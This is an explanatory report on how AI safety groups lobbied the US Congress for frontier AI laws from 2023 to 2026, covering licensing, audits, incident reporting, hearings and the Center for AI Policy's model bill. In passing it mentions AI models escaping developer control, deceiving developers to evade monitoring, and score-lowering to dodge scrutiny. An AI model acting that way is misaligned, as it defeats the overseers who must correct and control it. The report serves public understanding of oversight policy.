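# How AI safety groups have lobbied the US Congress for frontier AI laws, 2023 to 2026

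## What safety groups ask of Congress and how a bill becomes law

Since 2023 a handful of non-profit organisations have lobbied the United States Congress for laws on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, which sets them apart from the many groups that lobby on AI and copyright, jobs or discrimination. These safety groups write bills and policy outlines, brief members of Congress and their staff, supply witnesses for hearings, and endorse or oppose what members introduce. Six of them come up repeatedly:

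- The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that started in 2023, wrote complete bill texts for members to introduce.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, under the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies on AI policy more broadly, catastrophic risk included.
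- Encode began in 2020 as a youth movement under the name Encode Justice.
- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months.
- ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, presses lawmakers there and in Washington to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

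AI safety groups' requests range from published safety plans to an outright ban, and nearly all concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 and Trahan has since revised, defined these more precisely as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), including later fine-tuning. The July text also defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model could do so by giving someone otherwise unavailable help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack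 or an act that would be murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills use similar thresholds.

### The legislative tools

Licensing is the most demanding request. A developer would need a government permit before it trains, holds or releases a covered model. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy built its 2024 model bill around permits. Senator Adam Schiff's current bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives a similar account of summer 2026, when OpenAI held new models back to a limited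 preview at the government's request and launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after the administration approved. This arrangement is close to licensing, although no statute establishes it. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration over its standards for judging a model's risk, which Sen. Mark Warner's office described as opaque in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

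Mandatory evaluation means that a developer must let someone test its models for dangerous abilities. In an independent audit, an outside body checks the developer's models and safety practices. Bills differ mostly over who does the testing and auditing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private "independent verification organisations". The government would license these organisations to audit, which is different from licensing a developer to release a model. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, made the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) responsible for licensing them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI, called the US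 AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety plan, so it could pass the audit with a poor plan. A licensed organisation would also judge whether the plan was good enough, and report at least every six months, but only for the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

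Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the government when something has gone wrong. The same bill gave them 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they had reason to believe one had occurred. The term covered theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer had 24 hours to report it to law enforcement.

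Liability law lets courts make a developer pay for damage its model has caused, often because the developer breached its duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. With liability, no regulator has to know in advance which precautions are right, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

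Whistleblower protections bar employers from firing or otherwise punishing workers who report a danger. The argument for them is that a laboratory's own workers are best placed to notice problems inside it. The Great American AI Act draft had a section on whistleblowers, and CSIS found such protections in most of the state, international and industry frameworks it compared.

Emergency powers let an official halt a model at short notice. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains. The order could also cover models that companies used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify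 the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime, according to the bill summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

Safety groups have mostly fought preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Trump administration wants a light national standard that would override state laws, while California, New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their own frontier AI laws. A weak federal law with broad preemption could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The June 2026 draft proposed to override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In early December, none of the three main frontier AI bills on the table would preempt stronger state laws,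 a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable.

### From outline to law

An outside group can write a bill, but only a member of the House or Senate can introduce one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. A group that drafts model legislation therefore needs a member to introduce it.

Members of Congress often start with a framework, which is a short outline of what a law should contain, without legal text. On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published one for the SAFE AI Act and asked for feedback, as Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). About two weeks later they had a discussion draft, which is bill text that lawmakers publish for comment before they introduce it.

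Lobbyists can change a bill most easily at the draft stage, because nobody has to win a vote. The Great American AI Act draft ran to nearly 300 pages and drew heavy criticism for its preemption clause. In July, its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one co-sponsor, Representative Scott Peters, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. His thanks are weak evidence of who changed what, but they show that the sponsors had been taking comments.

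A bill gets a number when it is introduced and then goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over its contents. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and was still pending there in September 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiScan. Most bills stay in committee, because committees receive far more than they can handle and the chair decides which ones get attention. The chair may call a hearing, where invited witnesses speak and answer questions, but a bill can advance without one. It normally does need a markup, the session in which committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so most of the bargaining is over by the time the chair schedules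 one.

A united majority can move bills through the House quickly. Its leaders choose what comes to the floor. Most bills that get there pass under "suspension of the rules", with 40 minutes of debate, no amendments and a two-thirds vote. Most others need a special rule from the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, and can then pass by a simple majority. The leaders can also keep bills off the floor. In September 2026, with several AI bills waiting, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after Election Day (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

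Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Senators can therefore block a bill by threatening to prolong debate, a tactic known as a filibuster. The Senate can end debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the chamber votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths agree (usually 60 of the 100 senators), no more than 30 hours of consideration remain. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but the bill cannot reach it without those 60 votes, and the Senate often needs 60 votes just to take the bill up. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but any one senator can refuse. No party has held 60 seats since 2010, so a frontier AI law needs votes from both parties, and it makes news when a bill gains even one co-sponsor from the other party.

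Both chambers must then agree to the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first has passed. Otherwise, they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this is so rare that Congress typically has to accommodate the President's position beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service.

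### Shortcuts and deadlines

A measure that could never pass on its own can sometimes become law as part of a must-pass bill, which is one that Congress expects to pass every year. The main examples are the defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act) and the bills that fund the government. Few members will vote down the defence bill over an AI clause they dislike. Adding an unrelated measure is easier in the Senate, where amendments seldom have to concern the subject of the bill, than in the House, where they must unless a special rule waives the requirement. Opponents of AI regulation can use must-pass bills too, and the leaders who settle the final text can drop a clause without a recorded vote.

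Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote rule. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. But the Byrd rule lets any senator challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and waiving that rule takes 60 votes. A duty to test or license AI models would very probably fall to such a challenge. Opponents of state AI laws tried reconciliation in 2025, seeking a ten-year moratorium on those laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, but Congress eventually dropped it from the bill.

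Whatever its route, a bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The next Congress starts with a newly elected House and no pending bills, so a sponsor must reintroduce an unfinished bill under a new number and seek co-sponsors and committee time again. The weeks between the November election and 3 January are the lame-duck session, when members who have retired or lost their seats still vote. Leaders often use this session to finish the defence and spending bills, so it is often the last chance to attach other measures to them. According to a release that Targeted News Service carried, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, one month before the 119th Congress ends, and he will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by then.

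As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, and the reasons are disputed. Federal oversight rests largely on voluntary arrangements. CSIS describes two of them, a June 2026 executive order on government access to models before release and CAISI's testing agreements with five developers. Another is a White House deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

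## 2023: the first Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Congress took up the risks of frontier AI in two hearings in 2023, both before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Most of the senators at the hearings had social media in mind, and several said Congress had left that industry alone for too long and they did not want to make the same mistake with AI.

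### 16 May: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the senators for regulation when ChatGPT was six months old. He told them his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He was vaguer about how, but under questioning he mentioned voter manipulation, models that could help create new biological agents, and models that could copy themselves and escape their developer's control.

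Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge for a day. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

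Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line for licensing should fall. Altman replied that a threshold of training compute would be easiest, though it would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as changing a person's beliefs or helping to make a new pathogen. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models of 2023. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

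Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI companies, worried more about products already on the market. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and he expected persuasive lies on a scale nobody had seen. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a model access to the internet and source code, frightened him. He spoke briefly about long-term risk near the end, saying he did not think "that's where we are right now".

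Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration as his model for a law. A developer would have to make a safety case explaining why a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would review it before the product reached about 100 million people. An agency would then monitor products and could recall them. Marcus thought this probably required a cabinet-level organisation, and he also hoped for an international one.

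Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both of them about what the law should regulate. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an aeroplane. She said the rules for those products depend mainly on their use, and hardly on the wrench. She called regulating the technology apart from its applications "a serious error". Her concerns were biased decisions about credit, housing or jobs, and misinformation. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would assess the impact of those uses, tell people when they were dealing with an AI, and disclose how they had built and trained their models.

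For anyone worried about catastrophe, the weakness of this approach is that some dangers arise before a model is put to any particular use, such as the theft of a model that its developer has not yet released. Hirono raised a related problem at the hearing, which is that tools are hard to sort by use in advance because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked the three witnesses whether Congress should create an agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she did not think so, and on licences she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham said he could not understand her position on an agency. Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could at least imagine a need for a specialised agency, and she said she could.

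The senators were not yet thinking much about catastrophic risk. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear.

Hawley also asked about the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Nobody at the hearing defended it as written. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he supported it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to hold back mass deployment instead of research. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He added that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of time. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world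 would not wait, and Booker thought a pause would not happen. Licensing was therefore the strongest measure with real support at the hearing.

Hawley preferred lawsuits to a new agency. Agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, he said, and he suggested that Congress create a federal right for people harmed by generative AI to sue the companies. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley replied that the threat of being sued is powerful in itself.

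### 25 July: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The second hearing came much closer to the safety groups' concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three had signed a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, on the risk that AI could threaten all of humanity.

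Amodei based his case on the speed of AI progress. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) roughly measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these estimates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. He argued that Congress therefore had to write policy for the models of 2025 or 2026, which might be radically different from existing ones.

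He sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. He called the long-term risk of systems escaping human control "at least potentially real", but thought it was so abstract that lawmakers should approach it by practising on nearer problems. He spent most of his testimony on risks two to three years away, especially biological weapons.

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google or in a textbook. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless someone put safeguards in place. He gave the findings only at what he called a very coarse level of detail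 and offered senators a private briefing, so the public record contains his conclusion but not the supporting data.

Amodei made three recommendations:

- Secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, with strict cybersecurity standards for frontier developers.
- Require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests, at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. National security risks would come first, but the tests could also measure whether a system was able to escape control.
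- Pay for research on measurement, because the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

The second of these would work much like a licence, though he did not call it one, because a company could not release a model that failed. He accepted that rigorous standards might slow development substantially, given how hard AI systems were to control, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome".

Bengio was more worried about the systems themselves. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he reported that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability, which they had once put decades or even centuries away. In a post on the day of the hearing, he urged governments to limit who can access powerful systems and to ban those that are "not convincingly safe".

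In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) framed the danger as a problem of control, in which people would have to keep power forever over machines that eventually become more powerful than they are. He asked the senators for a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and for the recall of products that break the rules.

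Altman, Marcus and Amodei all wanted outsiders to check powerful models before release, and Bengio's ban would need a check of this kind to work. The three differed on who should run the checks. Altman wanted a new agency and Marcus a cabinet-level one, while Amodei suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an existing body that specialises in measurement.

The witnesses also differed on the burden of proof. Altman and Amodei proposed set tests for a model to pass. Marcus and Bengio wanted the developer to show that the system was safe, which is harder. A test finds only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and Amodei conceded that it was not easy to learn everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. But in 2023 nobody knew how to make a convincing safety case for a very powerful model, so Bengio's rule could have amounted to a ban on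 such models.

Safety groups were pleased with the July hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended both witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk. One observer, who posted *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, had planned to collect a few quotations on the subject and was surprised by how much there was. The same day, the Future of Life Institute published five requests in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), including audits, licences to deploy advanced systems, and a power to pause development.

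### The September framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a five-part outline for an AI law, about a page long. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The first part was the licensing regime. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, to limit industry influence and the movement of staff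 between the regulator and the companies.

The framework's second part was liability, which looks like Hawley's contribution. The oversight body could take action against AI companies, and private citizens could sue them, when the companies' systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that a court can recognise. Congress would make clear that AI companies are not covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The senators also wanted to directly prohibit harms that had already appeared, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.

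The third part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. A public database would record serious incidents. The fifth would give consumers a right to human review of important automated decisions and set strict limits on generative AI for children.

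WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) read the proposal as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. That is a fair reading, but the two senators had left most of the hard choices open:

- They gave no threshold for a "sophisticated" model, in compute, cost or capability, so nobody could tell which developers after OpenAI would need a licence.
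- They required a testing programme without naming a test or a passing score. On the text alone, a company could qualify by having the right programmes in place, whatever its tests found. This was weaker than what Altman and Amodei had proposed.
- They called for a new oversight body without saying where in the government it would sit or who would lead it. Nor did they give it a budget, which Blumenthal had treated as decisive in May: Congress could create ten agencies, he said then, and without money and scientific expertise the companies would "run circles around them".
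- They did not specify whether a developer needed the licence before training a model or only before releasing it.

Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly argued soon afterwards that Congress would have to define the key elements of licensing before anyone could issue a licence. At a House hearing in June, CSET's executive director had raised the idea of an agency to license AI software, so interest in the idea extended beyond one Senate subcommittee.

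The outline also contains little about catastrophic risks. It omits biological weapons and loss of control, although the July witnesses had discussed both. Pre-deployment testing could have covered them if the senators had written it that way. Safety groups liked the outline mostly because it proposed a regulator with the power to refuse a licence, and a later bill could direct that regulator to address the dangers they cared about.

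Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley never introduced a bill that covered all five parts of the framework. Their 2023 bill was much narrower and would have denied AI companies immunity under Section 230. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* links that bill with their next hearing, on 12 September, where executives from Microsoft and Nvidia testified. The two senators returned to frontier models in 2025 with a bill on testing, but it did not revive the rest of the framework.

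### Schumer's AI Insight Forums

The day after that hearing, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer began a separate series of nine AI Insight Forums, each on a different theme. He hosted them between September and December 2023 with Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich. The forums were held behind closed doors, so the participants' written statements are the best public record of what they argued.

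Safety groups and their allies took part in several of the AI Insight Forums. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the forum on innovation on 24 October. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he made five policy recommendations to the senators.

The forum that mattered most to these groups was the eighth, held on 6 December and titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, made the bluntest case, giving his reasons for expecting people to lose control of the future to very capable AI and telling the senators that the policy approach of the past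 fifty years would not work for it.

Russell also attended, and his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) drew partly on his July testimony. Bengio's statement for the forums went further than his advice in the summer. He wrote that regulators should have a secure, one-way off-switch for unsafe systems, and that governments should urgently fund research on building AI that does what people intend, under democratic and multilateral control. The research was a precaution in case regulation failed and dangerous AI appeared anyway.

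The forums gave these people a long conversation with the Senate's majority leader, which hearings rarely do. But the forums were not committees, so they could not hold a markup or produce a bill. They resulted in a policy roadmap, which Schumer and his three colleagues published in May 2024.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

The main objection to licensing came up at the first hearing, partly from people who favoured it. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator or bends the rules to its own benefit. He warned that the government might appear to act while nothing really changed, except that the burden of compliance would "keep out the little players". Blumenthal agreed that rules can help big companies get bigger and shut out competitors.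 Hawley had already said he expected capture to be the usual outcome.

This was awkward for Altman, because OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone and could afford the lawyers and auditors that the rules he was asking for would require. He replied that the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter duties for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers working below the threshold. He told Booker that only a handful of companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway, and that having so few to watch had some advantages for safety, as well as dangers.

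This answers part of the objection. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model, or trains a small model of its own, would not need a frontier licence and would lose little. The answer is weaker for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because it would need a licence just as it became a serious rival, and existing licence-holders would have an interest in making one hard to get. Altman had also said that a compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms improved, which would bring smaller developers under the rules.

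A broad exemption for open-source projects would protect competition but reduce safety somewhat. Amodei warned in July that bad actors could repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available.

A high threshold also does not prevent the other kind of capture, where the regulator depends on the companies for expertise. When Kennedy asked Altman whether anyone was qualified to run such an agency, Altman offered to send him recommendations. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules were a response to this worry. Blumenthal and Hawley did not adopt Altman's proposal to limit licensing to the leading companies. Their licences would also have covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, where a developer can be quite small, so the complaint about small companies applied more strongly to their framework than to his proposal.

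OpenAI has since become publicly much less supportive of regulation. When Altman next testified to Congress, at a May 2025 Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025). He had mentioned the same danger to Welch two years earlier, but as a risk to consider when designing a licensing agency.

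## The Center for AI Policy's model bills of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy launched a complete bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which filled most of the gaps in Blumenthal and Hawley's outline. A month earlier, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the center had presented the text as the legislative part of a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had approached more than 45 government offices, non-profits and laboratories.

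Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, was responsible for the drafting. He later wrote that warnings from people like Altman and Bengio had alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and wasted the opportunity. The small non-profit wrote a complete bill, he explained, so that the movement would be ready the next time, perhaps after an AI disaster.

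### Tiers, registration and monthly tests

The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. To limit AI companies' influence, senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work at those laboratories, so these rules would shrink an already small pool of recruits. The bill would partly make up for this by letting the agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of base salary for many posts.

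Developers' duties would depend on how much concern their system raised. Systems whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP would initially be classed as low-concern and have no restrictions. Systems above that threshold would be medium-concern by default, because they had a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks, such as speeding up work on biological weapons. A system would be high-concern if it already had such a capability, or if it was so close to the frontier of AI development that nobody fully understood the threats it posed.

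Training a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the 2024 threshold, would cost a start-up about $4 million in chip rental, not counting salaries, data and failed runs. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 per hour. The run would then take about 2 million chip-hours. Many more companies can afford this than can compete with OpenAI. The threshold in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act was a hundred times higher than the 2024 one.

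Before training, the start-up would have to register its plan with the agency. The plan would list the people responsible, the maximum compute, the system's purpose, where it would be trained (including any cloud service) and its final scores on benchmarks chosen by the agency. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the bill section by section and mostly liked it, found it odd to ask for scores before training had started. He also thought 10²⁴ FLOP was too low.

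During training, the start-up would test the system every month and report the results. If the system scored 80% on any of the benchmarks the bill used for this purpose, it would become high-concern and need permits, so the start-up would have to stop training. The monthly test was meant to catch models that turned out more capable than their size suggested. But a fixed score gets easier to reach as models improve, so unless the agency kept replacing the benchmarks, systems in the middle tier would routinely move into the top one.

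### Four permits and a score

A high-concern system would need four separate permits:

- The hardware permit would cover one particular collection of chips. A developer who wanted to add to it substantially would have to apply again.
- The training permit would cover one system with the features described in the application. New features would need a new permit.
- The model weights permit would let the holder possess one particular set of weights.
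- The deployment permit would cover the final version of a model and a specified set of users. A substantial change to either would need a new application.

Developers would need permission before training as well as before release, a point the Senate framework had left open. But they would also need many permits for ordinary business. Mowshowitz was not confident that officials would approve trivial changes quickly and still examine the risky ones closely.

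The bill would exempt systems that already existed. Narrow systems could use a fast track with a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that this list sorted systems by intended use, when the danger came from what the underlying model could do. Another reader of the bill, Jules Robins, worried about a model trained for a narrow purpose that requires broad abilities, such as forecasting supply and demand across the whole economy.

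The agency would score all other applications. It would have to write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year, but the bill listed what the rules should take into account. For a training permit, this included the system's maximum intended capabilities, the developer's explanation of why those were safe, its theory for predicting how capabilities would develop, and its plan for what to do if those predictions were wrong, up to a complete halt. The developer would also need to guard against the model escaping during training. For a deployment permit, officials would look for evidence that the system was robustly aligned (that it would reliably do what its developers intended) and for a way to monitor it and shut it down. They would also consider whether it could copy itself, speed up AI research or help with weapons.

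Among other factors, officials would consider the applicant's plans for insurance and for detecting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. They could attach conditions to a permit, such as outside audits, limits on compute or compulsory insurance.

Three officials, chosen at random from a pool the bill called "AI Judges", would have 60 days to decide each application, with help from private technical evaluators. A rejected developer could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

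If the start-up's model reached 80% partway through training, the start-up would have to wait for such a panel. About 1,400 chips could do the whole run in 60 days, so renting them idle for another 60 would double the computing bill. The start-up might then be refused, and it could not know beforehand what score would be enough.

The bill would not let officials automatically approve or reject an application for a model with open weights. They would have to weigh the benefits of open, collaborative development against the fact that anyone can download and modify such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. Mowshowitz thought this avoided the problem. A developer with open weights cannot trace users, prevent dangerous modifications or shut the system down, and anyone can train the safeguards away. By his count, an open model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, so he concluded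 that a high-concern model with open weights should be illegal.

The bill would also give the agency a year to define a further category, "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to set rules for deploying them. The agency would have to consider whether developers had mathematical proof that a system was robustly aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to replicate itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody could meet these criteria for a very powerful system. In practice, this part of the bill would work as a ban until researchers found much better safety methods.

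### Liability, crimes and emergency powers

AI developers would owe a duty of care, and both the government and private parties could sue them for harm. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness, with an exception for honest errors. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover full damages from any one responsible party. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not argue in its defense that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Mowshowitz supported civil liability but suspected that this version went too far.

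Developers could go to prison for 10 to 25 years if they defied an emergency order, trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or lied in an application. Working on a frontier model without applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz pointed out that this created a bad incentive, because a developer who expected a refusal would risk less by not applying. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny would also be a misdemeanour, but he thought it should be a felony because the tiers depended on accurate scores.

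The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists six main provisions, one of which would legally protect employees who report violations or other concerns.

The emergency powers attracted the most attention. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and any extension would need Congress's approval. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, seize model weights, restrict access to chips or impose a general moratorium. The agency's administrator could also act alone for a shorter time, though critics and the group disagreed about how long.

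### The critics and the replies

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means that the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts rarely allow it. The government can require approval before a company sells other products, as it does with new drugs, so the charge depends on whether a model counts as speech. Courts have treated source code as speech in some cases, but have also let the government regulate what software does. The bill would probably have been hardest to defend when applied to open weights, because a developer who posts files for anyone to download looks more like a publisher than one who sells access to a model.

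Mowshowitz complained that analysts at Cato call so many proposals unconstitutional that the charge is no longer very informative about a particular bill. That is a fair complaint about the critics, but it does not really answer the legal argument, and a judge would still have to decide whether the bill is constitutional.

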